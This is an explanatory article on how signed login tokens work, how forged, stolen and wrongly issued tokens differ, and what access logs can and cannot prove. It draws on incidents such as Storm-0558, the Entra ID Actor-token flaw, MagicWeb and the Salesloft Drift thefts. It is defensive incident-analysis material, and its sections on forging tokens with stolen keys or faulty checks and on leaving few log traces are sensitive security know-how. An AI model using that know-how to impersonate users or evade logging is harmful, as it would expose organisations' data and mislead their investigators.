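# Forged authentication tokens and what access logs can prove

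## How signed tokens work and where the name in a log comes from

A token is a signed digital statement that a named user or program may use a service. Large organisations use tokens so that employees can log in once and then move between email, file storage and other services without typing a password for each. A system called the identity provider checks who someone is and issues the tokens. The service, which technical standards call the relying party or service provider, accepts a token and gives access to data. This arrangement is called single sign-on, or federation, particularly where different organisations run the identity provider and the service.

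Services also keep logs, and an entry for a file usually includes the name of the account that read it. After a suspected theft, these entries may be the best evidence of who took what. For example, anyone who copies a trained AI model's weights, the files of learned numbers that make up the model, can run it. A developer therefore has good reason to log every read of those files, so it can trace which accounts opened them after a leak. How useful an entry is as evidence depends on how the account name got into it.

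### One employee opens one file

Suppose that J. Meyer, who works in a company's finance department, starts the day by clicking a link to a spreadsheet in the company's cloud file store. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), break the usual sequence into six steps. For Meyer they run as follows:

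1. Meyer's browser asks the file store for the spreadsheet.
2. The file store finds no current login for this browser and redirects it to the company's identity provider.
3. The identity provider looks up its policy for the file store, which here requires a password and a code from a phone, and asks Meyer for both.
4. Meyer supplies them. The identity provider issues a token that identifies Meyer and hands it to the browser.
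5. The browser passes the token to the file store, which verifies it and then consults its own access rules to see whether Meyer may open this spreadsheet.
6. The file store opens the spreadsheet.

The file store never receives Meyer's password and holds no passwords that could be stolen. The company can also set its login rules in one place.

If Meyer opens the payroll application half an hour later, the identity provider still has Meyer's session open and can issue a second token without requiring another login. The second token has a new issue time but also includes the time Meyer last logged in, so the payroll application can require a new login if thirty minutes is too long ago.

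### Signing and checking

Step 5 depends on the signature. The identity provider holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. It uses the private key, called the signing key, to compute a signature from the token's contents. The public key can only be used to check signatures. The file store uses it to calculate whether the signature matches the contents, and the check fails if even one character of the contents has been changed. Since nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, the identity provider can post the public key on the web for any service to fetch. A service that fetched an impostor's public key would accept the impostor's tokens, so Galluzzo and Regenscheid require an encrypted web connection for publishing the key, and further integrity protection where feasible.

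Some systems use one shared secret, instead of a key pair, to both sign and check tokens, so any service that can check a token could also make one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against this because shared keys are harder to replace, scale badly and need more protection. The one advantage they grant is that if every pairing of identity provider and service has its own secret, the loss of one secret exposes only that pairing.

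A valid signature shows that someone who could use the private key signed the token's exact contents. The signer could be the identity provider or anyone else who obtained the key, since tokens made by either would pass the same check.

### What the token carries

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), NIST's final guideline on federated login, requires the fields in the table below in a token that identifies its user in the ordinary way. The values shown are invented.

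| Field | In Meyer's token | What the file store does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's identity provider | Compares it with the provider it expects |
| Subject | q7Xe-41 | Finds the matching account |
| Audience | The company's file store | Rejects the token if it names only other services |
| Issue time | 09:00:20 | Works out the token's age |
| Validity period | 09:00:20 to 10:00:20 | Rejects the token outside these times |
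| Authentication time | 09:00:18 | Decides whether the login is recent enough |
| Identifier | A long value unique to this token | Rejects a second use of the same token |
| Signature and key identifier | The signature, and a label for the key behind it | Picks the right public key and checks the signature |

At the higher assurance levels in the NIST guideline, the token must also contain a nonce, a random value that the service put in its request. The nonce lets the service tie the token to a login it asked for.

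The table doesn't contain Meyer's name. Above the lowest assurance level, Temoshok and colleagues forbid subject identifiers that contain plain usernames, email addresses or employee numbers, so the file store may receive an opaque string and look it up in its own list of accounts. The string identifies a user only in combination with the issuer. Two identity providers might each have a user q7Xe-41, and a service that ignored the issuer could mistake one person for the other. Other systems put a readable username or email address in the token, which the service can copy directly.

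*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines one common token format. A signed JSON Web Token has three parts: a header that names the signing method, the set of fields, and the signature. Each part is encoded as text, and the parts are joined by full stops. Anyone who obtains the token can read it unless the issuer has also encrypted it, because the signature only prevents undetected changes.

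The format is also much less strict than the NIST rules. Jones and colleagues give standard names to the issuer, subject, audience, time and identifier fields but make all of them optional. Their example token has an issuer called "joe", an expiry time in March 2011 and a field named "is_root" set to true, with no subject or audience. Each organisation decides which fields a token must have, and a field protects a service only if the service checks it.

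### Identity, access and refresh tokens

Meyer's token is an identity token, which describes a user and a login. An access token carries only a few attributes, such as a user ID, and grants access to particular data or functions. Programs rely heavily on access tokens when they request data from one another through an application programming interface (API), often with no person involved. For instance, a nightly backup job may run under a service account, which identifies a program rather than a person, and get its access token without anyone typing a password.

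A program exchanges a refresh token for a new identity or access token when the old one expires, which allows identity and access tokens to be short-lived. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that these tokens last no more than an hour, while refresh tokens may last longer. The identity provider can end a session by refusing the next exchange.

Two families of standards cover most uses of signed authentication tokens. The Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) is older and best suited to web applications, and its tokens are called assertions. OpenID Connect is newer, works better than SAML with mobile apps and APIs, and uses JSON Web Tokens as its identity tokens. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes OpenID Connect, describes it as a simple identity layer on top of OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting programs access to data.

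Under either standard, the token is commonly a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define as a token that anyone holding it can use in the same ways as any other holder. A program attaches the token to its request, and the service checks the token without requiring further proof from the sender, so a copy on another computer works as well as the original. The replay check in the table gives an identity token some protection, since a service that performs this check accepts each one only once. An access token normally has no such protection, because a program sends the same one with repeated requests until it expires. Stronger designs also require the user to prove possession of a separate key or device, but they make logging in more laborious, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid do not expect most systems to adopt the strictest of them.

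### Stateless and stateful checking

The file store verified Meyer's token using only the token, the public key and a clock. This is stateless checking, in which the service relies only on the token's signature and contents. In stateful checking, the service also consults the issuer's record of which tokens or sessions are currently valid.

Stateful tokens can be built in more than one way. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised a query that a service uses to ask the issuer whether a token is still active. Jones and Hardt also allow a token that is just a reference, too long to guess, which the service may have to send to the issuer to find out what it stands for.

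Stateful checking is usually more secure than stateless checking, but large systems tend to avoid it, mostly because of load. A service that handles ten thousand API requests a second would send the identity provider ten thousand queries a second, and it would stop working if the identity provider went down. Central session records also work poorly between organisations, because a service in one may have no access to the other's session server. A signed token carries everything the service needs, so the identity provider can issue it once and take no part in later requests. Many organisations use both methods.

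Stateless checking makes a token hard to revoke. If the company closes Meyer's account at 09:10, an access token issued at 09:00 with a one-hour lifetime still works until 10:00 at any service that checks only the signature and the fields. When a user has many access tokens in circulation, Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe revoking them all as "extremely complicated if not technically impossible". Short lifetimes, the usual remedy, limit the problem but don't remove it.

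### The two log entries

By the time the spreadsheet is open, two systems have each written something down. The identity provider has an issuance record, its log entry for the token. The file store has an access record, its log entry for what the account read. In simplified form they might look like this:

| | Issuance record | Access record |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by | Identity provider | File store |
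| Time | 09:00:20 | 09:00:24 |
| Account | J. Meyer | J. Meyer |
| Event | Issued a token for the file store after password and phone code | Opened the budget spreadsheet |
| Network address | 203.0.113.15 | 203.0.113.15 |

Real logs have more fields, and vendors arrange them differently. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want every component in the chain to keep tamper-resistant logs of token events. They also want cloud providers to make information about their logs available to the US agencies that use their services.

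The identity provider wrote "J. Meyer" in its log after checking a password and a phone code, while the file store wrote the same name because an acceptable token carried Meyer's identifier. The file store took no part in the login. Temoshok and colleagues note that a service in this position cannot determine for itself how thorough the authentication was and must rely on what the identity provider reports. A stateless check also doesn't consult the issuance record, so the file store would have written the same access record even if the identity provider's log had contained no matching entry.

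Even in honest use, a single issuance record in the identity provider's log can correspond to a whole day of access records in the file store's log. After the file store accepts a token, it opens its own session with Meyer's browser, and that session usually lasts much longer than the token. If Meyer opens another spreadsheet at 14:30, the file store may take the name from the session that began at 09:00. It then writes a new access record, but the identity provider issues no new token and so logs nothing.

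## Forged, stolen and wrongly issued tokens

Suppose the file store's log shows J. Meyer's account opening the budget spreadsheet at 03:12, when Meyer was asleep. An intruder could have got in as Meyer with any of three kinds of token:

- A forged token comes from the intruder. The identity provider had no part in making it, but the service accepts it.
- A stolen token is genuine. The identity provider issued it to Meyer, and the intruder copied it.
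- A wrongly issued token also comes from the identity provider, but the provider issued it to the intruder or put false contents in it.

To classify a token, an investigator needs to find out who made it. If the identity provider did, the investigator also needs to know who received it and whether its contents were true. An intruder who edits a genuine token and gets it accepted has forged a token, because the identity provider never signed the edited contents. Galluzzo and Regenscheid likewise treat making and modifying a token as a single threat.

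The kinds differ in what the intruder needs, what the logs show and how a defender can end the access.

| | Forged | Stolen | Wrongly issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intruder must control | The signing key, or merely access to a service that checks tokens badly | A copy of the token, taken from the holder's device or a supplier's server | A user's login, a program that a user has been tricked into authorising, or the identity provider itself |
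| Issuance record | None for this token | Yes, for the real holder | Usually yes, but for the intruder's login or for a login with false details |
| Account in the access record | Any account the intruder chooses | The real holder's | The account the intruder got into, or any account if the intruder controls the identity provider |
| Does a password change end the access? | No | Often not | Only if the intruder depends on the password, and existing tokens may work until they expire |
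| Does multifactor login stop it? | No | No, the holder has already completed it | It can stop someone who has only a password, but not someone who controls the identity provider |
| Does replacing the signing key end it? | Yes if the intruder stole the key, usually not if the service checks badly | Only until the thief uses a refresh token | No, the intruder can obtain a token signed with the new key |
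| What does end it | Replacing the key or repairing the check, then ending open sessions | Revoking the tokens and ending open sessions | Closing the intruder's way in, then revoking tokens and ending sessions |

A password change does little against forged and stolen tokens, since the service never receives the password. Whether the change cancels Meyer's refresh tokens depends on the identity provider. Multifactor login, such as Meyer's password and phone code, happens before the identity provider issues a token, so someone who already holds a token the service accepts skips it.

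Replacing the signing key invalidates every token signed with the old one, including genuine tokens, once services stop trusting the old public key. But a thief who also holds a refresh token can exchange it for an access token signed with the new key, and sessions that a service has already opened may continue.

Criminals steal tokens in bulk with malware that copies saved logins from infected computers. Okta, a company that sells identity services, examined a collection of stolen data released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026), the data came from 5,871 computers and contained 44,791 different JSON Web Tokens, of which 555 were probably for AI services. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted tokens, which a thief can use without being able to read them. Only 1,843 of all these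 tokens, about 4%, were still valid on the day of release.

### Two routes to a forged token

An intruder with the signing key can make tokens that pass every check in the previous section's table. The intruder chooses the account, the service and the times, and can add a statement that the user completed multifactor login. When the token is a SAML assertion, this attack is called Golden SAML, and the SolarWinds intruders used it.

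Without the key, an intruder needs a service that checks tokens badly. The service might ignore the signature, or accept a genuine signature from a key that has no authority over the account. In 2023, the intruders known as Storm-0558 needed both a stolen key and a bad check. They had a Microsoft signing key from 2016, meant only for consumer accounts, and Microsoft's email service wrongly accepted tokens signed with it for business and government accounts.

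An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge tokens that work at every service that trusts the key, however carefully those services check them. To stop this, all of those services must stop trusting the key. A faulty check exposes only the services that share the fault, but anyone who discovers it can exploit it until someone fixes the software.

### Golden tickets in Windows networks

Forgery with a stolen key was a known problem inside company networks before the cloud cases. Windows networks use a login protocol called Kerberos, in which a server called the domain controller gives each user a ticket at login. The user's computer then uses that ticket to get others for file servers, databases and other services. The domain controller protects login tickets with a secret key that belongs to a built-in account called krbtgt. In 2014 Benjamin Delpy, who wrote the security tool Mimikatz,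 and Alva Duckwall explained at the Black Hat security conference how an intruder with this key could make a login ticket for any user, with any group memberships. These forgeries became known as golden tickets. Changing the impersonated user's password doesn't invalidate one. Administrators have to reset the krbtgt password twice, because the domain controller also accepts tickets made under the previous password. One intrusion can produce both forged and wrongly issued tokens, because the domain controller issues its own tickets in exchange for the forged login ticket. The tickets it issues can have ordinary issuance records.

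### A forged token without a stolen key: Entra ID in 2025

Entra ID is the identity provider behind Microsoft 365 and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each customer organisation has its own area, called a tenant, and an administrator of one tenant should have no power in another. In *One Token to rule them all*, security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema (2025) describes a flaw that removed this separation. Mollema could have used it to take over any tenant in the world, except probably those in Microsoft's national clouds, which sign tokens with their own keys.

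The flaw concerned how Microsoft's services act for users. When Exchange, the email service, needed to look something up in the company directory on Meyer's behalf, it used an undocumented credential called an Actor token, which was signed by Microsoft and lasted 24 hours. Exchange placed the Actor token inside a second, unsigned token that named the user. The receiving service accepted the name because a valid Actor token came with it.

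Both tokens also identified a tenant. The Azure AD Graph API, an older interface for managing Entra ID, failed to check that the Actor token came from the tenant whose data the sender was requesting. An intruder could therefore obtain an Actor token in their own tenant and act as any user in another, including a Global Admin, who has full control of a tenant. Conditional Access, the Entra ID feature that lets customers restrict logins by device or location, did not apply to these tokens, so customers could not have blocked the attack with stricter settings.

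The resulting token can be called forged because the intruder would have written the part that named the user. Microsoft's signature covered only the Actor token inside it. The attack required no stolen key, and replacing Microsoft's signing key would have achieved little, since the intruder could have requested another Actor token signed with the new key.

The victim's logs would have shown very little:

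| What the intruder does | Log entry in the victim's tenant |
|---|---|
| Obtains an Actor token | None. Microsoft did not log these requests, and an entry would have belonged to the intruder's own tenant |
| Names a user in the second token | None. Entra ID plays no part in this step |
| Reads the directory | None. The API had no request log |
| Changes the directory | Usually an audit entry with the impersonated administrator's username |

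An intruder could thus have read users' personal details, security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops without leaving a trace. Exchange made the second type of token without contacting Entra ID, so even an issuance log for those tokens would have been empty during normal use. An investigator therefore could not have treated a missing issuance record as a sign of forgery.

Changes left a better clue, because the audit entry combined the administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for this mismatch. It excludes changes to groups because Exchange legitimately uses Actor tokens to create some groups, which produces the same mismatch.

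Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August Microsoft stopped applications from using their own credentials to obtain Actor tokens for this API. It listed the flaw publicly as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September and said, in a notice quoted by SecurityWeek, that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve".

Microsoft found no abuse in its internal monitoring data. Customers have no good way to check that conclusion. They can search their audit logs for suspicious changes, but those logs would not show an intruder who only read the directory.

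### An altered identity provider: MagicWeb

In August 2022 Microsoft (2022) described malware called MagicWeb, which it had found while investigating a break-in. The victim used Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), identity provider software that an organisation runs on its own servers. A group that Microsoft then called Nobelium, and now calls Midnight Blizzard, had gained administrator rights on the AD FS server. The group installed an altered copy of a file that AD FS loads for debugging, replacing the original, and the copy ran whenever AD FS started.

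Ordinary employees could log in as before. But when someone presented a login certificate that contained a particular marker, the altered code skipped the normal checks and let AD FS issue a token for whichever user the request named, even if the certificate's signature was invalid. If the token lacked a statement that the user had completed multifactor login, the code added one.

Microsoft distinguishes MagicWeb from Golden SAML, in which the intruder exploits the signing certificate. With MagicWeb, the organisation's real identity provider makes the token and signs it in the usual way, so the token is wrongly issued rather than forged.

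It is useful in practice to separate MagicWeb tokens from forged ones, although one can argue that they are forged because the intruders' code decided what went into them. AD FS can log the issue of a MagicWeb token, so a search for tokens with no issuance record may miss it. Replacing the signing key also doesn't help while the altered server is still running, because the server will use the new key to sign the intruders' tokens too.

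Investigators have to examine the contents of the issuance records. When detailed logging is on, AD FS event 501 includes the permitted uses listed in a login certificate. Microsoft advises checking these for values that the organisation's own certificate system never issues. It also advises searching the AD FS folders for program files that Microsoft did not sign. Many organisations exclude those folders from security scans because scanning slows the server. A log kept only on the altered server is weak evidence, since the intruders had administrator rights there and might have changed it.

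Microsoft judged that the group used MagicWeb against few targets. A year earlier, the company had reported another of the group's tools, FoggyWeb, which could copy an AD FS server's configuration database and decrypt its signing certificates. With those, an intruder can forge tokens on any computer. Responders who find intruders on an AD FS server therefore have to consider both possibilities. They should rebuild the server before they replace the key, or the intruders may be able to copy the new key too.

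### Tokens stolen from a supplier: Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from users of Drift, a chatbot for company websites sold by Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, so Drift held tokens that opened their Salesforce accounts. The thefts involved neither a stolen signing key nor an altered identity provider. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and access keys. Google, where Larsen and colleagues work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

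One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which published a timeline based on its logs (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August with the stolen Drift credential and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the Salesforce job that had done the copying, but enough log entries survived for Cloudflare to reconstruct the theft. Cloudflare searched the copied text and found 104 tokens for its own services, which customers could have used to control their Cloudflare accounts. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

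This is almost the reverse of the Entra ID case. The tokens were genuine, and Salesforce had logged what the intruder did with them, but the activity appeared under Drift's connection, which the customers had authorised. Larsen and colleagues told investigators to check what that connection had done, from which network addresses and with which software.

The intruder did not need any employee's password or phone code, because Drift connected to Salesforce without anyone logging in. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, which the revocation did not cover, and used them to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

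A similar theft took place in June 2026 at Klue, which sells market intelligence. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) reports that an intruder got in with an old credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never removed. The intruder then took tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts and used them to read the customers' data. Salesforce's logs recorded this activity under the name of Klue's legitimate application, Klue Battlecards. One clue was a burst of failed requests for tables that were too large or that the account had no permission to read, which Klue's software would not normally make. Poireault's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (2026) reports that the victims included at least five cybersecurity companies. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, recommended revoking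 the tokens connected to Klue and ending its open sessions.

### Why responders confuse the kinds

The 03:12 entry in the file store's log could look the same whether the intruder forged a token for Meyer, stole Meyer's token or logged in with Meyer's password. The evidence that separates these cases is mostly in the identity provider's log, which another team or company may keep. A missing issuance record in that log might point to forgery, but the identity provider may have deleted old entries, or the file store may have been relying on a session that began the day before.

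Intruders also change methods during a campaign. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes attacks on Salesforce customers that began with wrongly issued tokens, which the attackers obtained by tricking employees into authorising a malicious application. Later they stole genuine tokens from suppliers whose products connected to Salesforce. In both phases the attackers extracted data through Salesforce's ordinary API, and their requests looked normal.

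Standard checklists don't always cover all three kinds. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's table of threats covers false or altered tokens, tokens used at the wrong service, repeated use of a token, and theft of a signing key, but it has no separate entry for an identity provider that issues tokens to an intruder. Although they don't present the table as complete, a response team that worked only from it could overlook an attack like MagicWeb.

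Responders who mistake a forged token for a stolen one may reset Meyer's password, revoke Meyer's tokens and close the case. An intruder who has the signing key can then forge a token in a colleague's name and get back in. The responders' search will also have been too narrow, because the intruder could have used any account at any service that trusts the key.

Mistaking stolen tokens for forged ones can lead a company to replace its signing key. This may force thousands of employees to log in again and can lock them out of any service that is slow to fetch the new public key. If the intruder stole one of Meyer's refresh tokens, it may still work after the key is replaced.

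Cancelling stolen tokens can still leave customers at risk if they don't know about the theft. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the existing tokens, but did not tell them that the tokens had been stolen (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Cloudflare did not learn that the theft affected it until 23 August, so before then it had no reason to search its support cases for passwords and keys that the intruder might already be using.

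## What a log entry naming a user proves

The 03:12 entry in the file store's log shows J. Meyer's account opening the budget spreadsheet. An investigator who concludes that Meyer opened it is relying on six premises:

1. The log is complete and unaltered.
2. The file store checked the token properly.
3. Only the identity provider could sign with the signing key.
4. The identity provider signed only after authenticating Meyer, and not someone else using Meyer's password.
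5. The token, and the session that the file store opened with it, stayed with Meyer.
6. Meyer controlled the device that sent the request.

If all six are true, Meyer opened the file. If any is false, Meyer may still have opened it, but the entry alone can't prove it. Usually all six are true, so people reading a log rarely think about them.

No single team can check the whole list. The file store's administrators can examine their own log and software, but they have to ask the identity provider's operators about the signing key and the login. Someone also has to examine Meyer's laptop for malware that could have copied a token or taken control of the machine.

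### Which premise fails

Each kind of false token invalidates a different step in the inference from a log entry to the user it names, and so do two other kinds of interference that involve no false token.

| What the intruder did | Premise that fails | What can still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Stole the signing key and forged a token | Only the identity provider could sign | The file store checked the token correctly, and Meyer's password and laptop are safe |
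| Forged a token that a faulty check let through, as in the Entra ID flaw | The file store checked the token properly | Nobody stole the signing key, and Meyer's password and laptop are safe |
| Stole Meyer's token | The token stayed with Meyer | Meyer logged in normally, and the file store checked the token correctly |
| Logged in with Meyer's password, or altered the identity provider as MagicWeb did | The identity provider signed only after authenticating Meyer | Nobody stole the signing key, and the file store checked the token correctly |
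| Operated Meyer's laptop by remote control | Meyer controlled the device | Everything about the token is genuine |
| Changed the log | The log is complete and unaltered | Everything about the token is genuine, if there was one |

One intrusion can break several premises, as Storm-0558's did. Malware that copies a token from a laptop can often control the laptop too.

### What remains true when the token is forged

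The file store observes some of the facts in an access record directly and copies others from the token. A forger controls only the contents of the token and the request. The table shows a fuller version of the 03:12 entry than the one shown earlier.

| Field | Where the file store gets it | If the token is forged |
|---|---|---|
| File opened | Its own operation | Still true |
| Time | Its own clock | Still true |
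| Network address | The connection | Still the address of the computer that connected, though that computer may only have relayed the request |
| Application | The route by which the request arrived, such as the website or the API | The route is still true, but the sender can give a false name for the software used |
| Key identifier | The public key that matched the signature | Someone signed with the matching private key, provided the file store really checked |
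| Account | The token | Unsupported |
| Time and method of login | The token | Unsupported |

The company therefore still knows that someone opened the budget spreadsheet at 03:12, and from which address, but it can't tell who. It can still work out what the reader learned and warn anyone affected.

Deleting the entry does more damage, because the company loses the record of the read as well as the name, and may never learn that anyone opened the spreadsheet. A service that doesn't log reads leaves its customers in the same position, as the Azure AD Graph API did in the Entra ID case.

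Deleting a log entry also requires some control over the log, whereas forging a token requires none, because the file store itself writes the misleading entry. The tamper-resistant logs that Galluzzo and Regenscheid call for are a good defence against deletion, but they also preserve entries that name the wrong user.

### Was there an intrusion, what was taken, and who did it?

These are separate questions, and a log with a false name in it can be good evidence on one and nearly useless on another.

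The account name does not suggest an intrusion, since Meyer is allowed to open the spreadsheet, but the hour, the address or the number of files may look wrong. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that many real token compromises could be detected only by monitoring account activity and examining cloud service logs. The US State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion in its email access records.

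Access records are most useful for establishing what was taken. If investigators know that an intruder used Meyer's account between 03:00 and 03:20, the entries for those twenty minutes show what the intruder opened. If Meyer was working at the same time, investigators can try to separate the two by address or session. Where they can't, they have to treat everything the account opened as possibly taken. After the theft of a signing key, the same caution applies to every account at every service that accepts tokens signed with that key. Investigators need to distinguish the intruder's reads from the employees' reads, but they don't need to know who the intruder is.

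Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, distinguishes between attributing an attack to the machine it came from, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's hypothetical scenario, an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who works for a Russian crime group, has broken into Karen's computer and is using it as a relay. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco.

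The address in the victim's log leads only to Karen's computer. Even that step can fail, because an internet provider may share one address among many customers or soon delete its records of who used each address. Investigators then need access to Karen's computer to find the next link, and after that they may need help from the Greek authorities. Lin concludes that attribution always carries some uncertainty and that it draws on intelligence and political history as well as technical traces.

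How far to trace an access depends on what the company is deciding. To block further access, it may need to identify only the machine, but to dismiss an employee, it needs to identify the person. The name "J. Meyer" in an access record is misleading because it seems to identify a person, when the file store has only an account.

### How much a clean review is worth

After a suspected breach, a company may announce that it has reviewed its logs and found no sign of unauthorised access. The value of that statement depends on whether the review would have detected an intrusion if there had been one.

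Suppose a company believes there is a 1% chance that someone has used a forged token to steal its files. Its staff search the access logs for unknown names and find none. A forger would have used a real employee's name, so this result is equally likely whether or not there was a forgery, and the chance stays at 1%.

The staff then run a better check, such as comparing access records with issuance records. It catches 80% of forgeries, and it raises no alarm in 95% of the cases where nothing is wrong. The arithmetic is easiest to follow across 10,000 companies in the same position, of which 100 have suffered a forgery:

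| Result | Companies with a forgery | Companies without | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Search for unknown names finds nothing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Better check raises no alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% |
| Better check raises an alarm | 80 | 495 | 14% |

If the better check raises no alarm, the chance of forgery is 20 out of 9,425, or about 0.2%, roughly a fifth of what it was before the check. A check that caught only 20% of forgeries would miss 80 of the 100, and the chance would fall only to about 0.8%.

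Repeating the same check adds little, because a forgery that passed it once will probably pass it again. The company would do better to add a check that relies on different evidence.

Forgery is rare, so most alarms are false. In the last row, the chance of forgery after an alarm is only about 14%, which is high enough to justify an investigation but weak grounds for accusing anyone.

### Does the signature prevent a denial?

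Security standards often describe digital signatures as providing *non-repudiation*, which in its strong sense means that a signer cannot later deny having signed. A control in NIST's security catalogue, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation*, requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed an action. If a signed token provided such evidence, Meyer could not dispute the 03:12 entry.

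NIST's glossary lists definitions of *non-repudiation* that vary considerably. The strongest is an inability to deny responsibility for an act. The digital signature standard refers to data that came from "a specific entity in possession of the private key", which assumes that only one entity has the key. NIST's key management guidance gives a weaker definition, describing a service that helps a third party determine whether a given entity signed a message.

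Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, separates two ideas that these definitions tend to merge. Technical non-repudiation is the assurance that if a public key validates a signature, the matching private key made it. Legal non-repudiation concerns how well anyone can establish who possessed or controlled the private key. The mathematics supports the technical claim very strongly but doesn't show who held the key. Shirey adds that a non-repudiation service supplies evidence for use in a dispute but doesn't prevent anyone from denying what they did.

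*The myth of non repudiation* (2012), published in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, raises the same difficulty about signing keys. It asks how anyone could prove that a key was under the signer's sole control, since the signer might not know of a break-in. It also points out that people usually log in to their signing system with a username and password, which are much weaker than the signature.

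The claim is weaker still for login tokens, because the identity provider, not Meyer, signed the statement about Meyer. At most, the signature could prevent the identity provider from denying that it issued the token, and after a key theft even that denial might be true. If the identity provider and the file store share a secret instead of using a key pair, either could have made the signature, so it can't settle a dispute between them.

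There may also be no signature left to examine. Shirey's stages of a full non-repudiation service include keeping the evidence and verifying it again when a dispute arises. But services generally avoid logging whole tokens, because anyone who could read the log could use the tokens that had not expired. Usually only a line of text containing Meyer's name survives, and neither Meyer nor the identity provider signed it.

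A system that also required a signature from a key on Meyer's laptop would link each read much more closely to that machine. But malware on the laptop could request signatures too, so the company would still have to show that Meyer was in control.

### When the account holder is innocent

An intruder who can choose any account will choose one with permission to open the file. The log will then show the name of someone who had that permission, and perhaps a motive, so investigators may think they have found an insider.

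Clean test results can wrongly strengthen the case against the user named in the log. Suppose the company finds that Meyer's laptop has no malware and that Meyer's password has not leaked. These findings make a stolen token or a stolen login less likely. Investigators who have thought only of those explanations will conclude that Meyer did it, but they should expect the same results if someone forged a token with a stolen key.

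Suppose somebody has leaked a budget spreadsheet that twenty employees can open. Before looking at the log, the investigators consider it equally likely that the culprit was an employee using their own account or an intruder with the signing key. If they suspect every employee equally, each has a 2.5% chance of being responsible. The log names Meyer. If an intruder would pick one of the twenty accounts at random, the initial chance that an intruder did it under Meyer's name was also 2.5%. The two explanations are now equally likely, so the log entry has raised the probability that Meyer is responsible from 2.5% to 50% and left the probability of an intruder at 50%.

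The entry clears the other nineteen employees and shifts their share of the suspicion to Meyer. It doesn't show whether the culprit was an employee or an intruder. If Meyer's account can open more folders than any other, and an intruder would have picked it half the time, the chance that Meyer did it falls to about 9%. Even the 50% figure falls short of the civil standard of proof in common law countries, which requires a claim to be more likely than not, and is far below the criminal standard.

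In a more everyday case that Lin describes, a spreadsheet disappears from the computer of Bill, a human resources employee. Network records show that it was deleted the evening before from the computer of his supervisor, Susan, who denies deleting it. Susan may be lying or have forgotten, someone may have tricked her into deleting the file, or an intruder may have impersonated her. All six premises can be true even if Susan was tricked, because they establish only what Meyer or Susan did, not what either intended.

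Organisations have done great harm by treating system records as proof of dishonesty. In Britain, subpostmasters, who run local post office branches, had to use Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office required them to make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors wrongly charged more than 900 of them with offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself.

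Mr Justice Fraser examined the Horizon software in the High Court of Justice's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). According to a Post Office board paper summarising the findings, there was a "material risk" that bugs had caused shortfalls in branches, and Fujitsu could edit branch data remotely under "inadequate" controls. The scandal arose from faulty records rather than forged tokens, and from the assumption that a figure in a branch's accounts must reflect what the subpostmaster had done.

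Payment law is more careful about inferring that a person acted because a record names them. Under the regulation headed *Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* in the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. Even then, a record that someone used the customer's card or login is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment or acted fraudulently. A provider that alleges fraud must give the customer supporting evidence. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, as reproduced on the legal website Lewik, has nearly the same rule.

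These rules don't cover an employer reading its own file logs, but they would suit that case well. The company would have to show that its systems had worked properly before relying on the 03:12 entry, and it would need other evidence that Meyer was responsible.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that a token was forged just because it could have been. A dishonest employee can open a file, leak it and then blame a forger. The company can test that claim by checking its issuance records. An issuance record for Meyer at 03:11, with a password and phone code from Meyer's usual address, would make forgery much less likely, though someone could still have stolen the token or taken control of the laptop.

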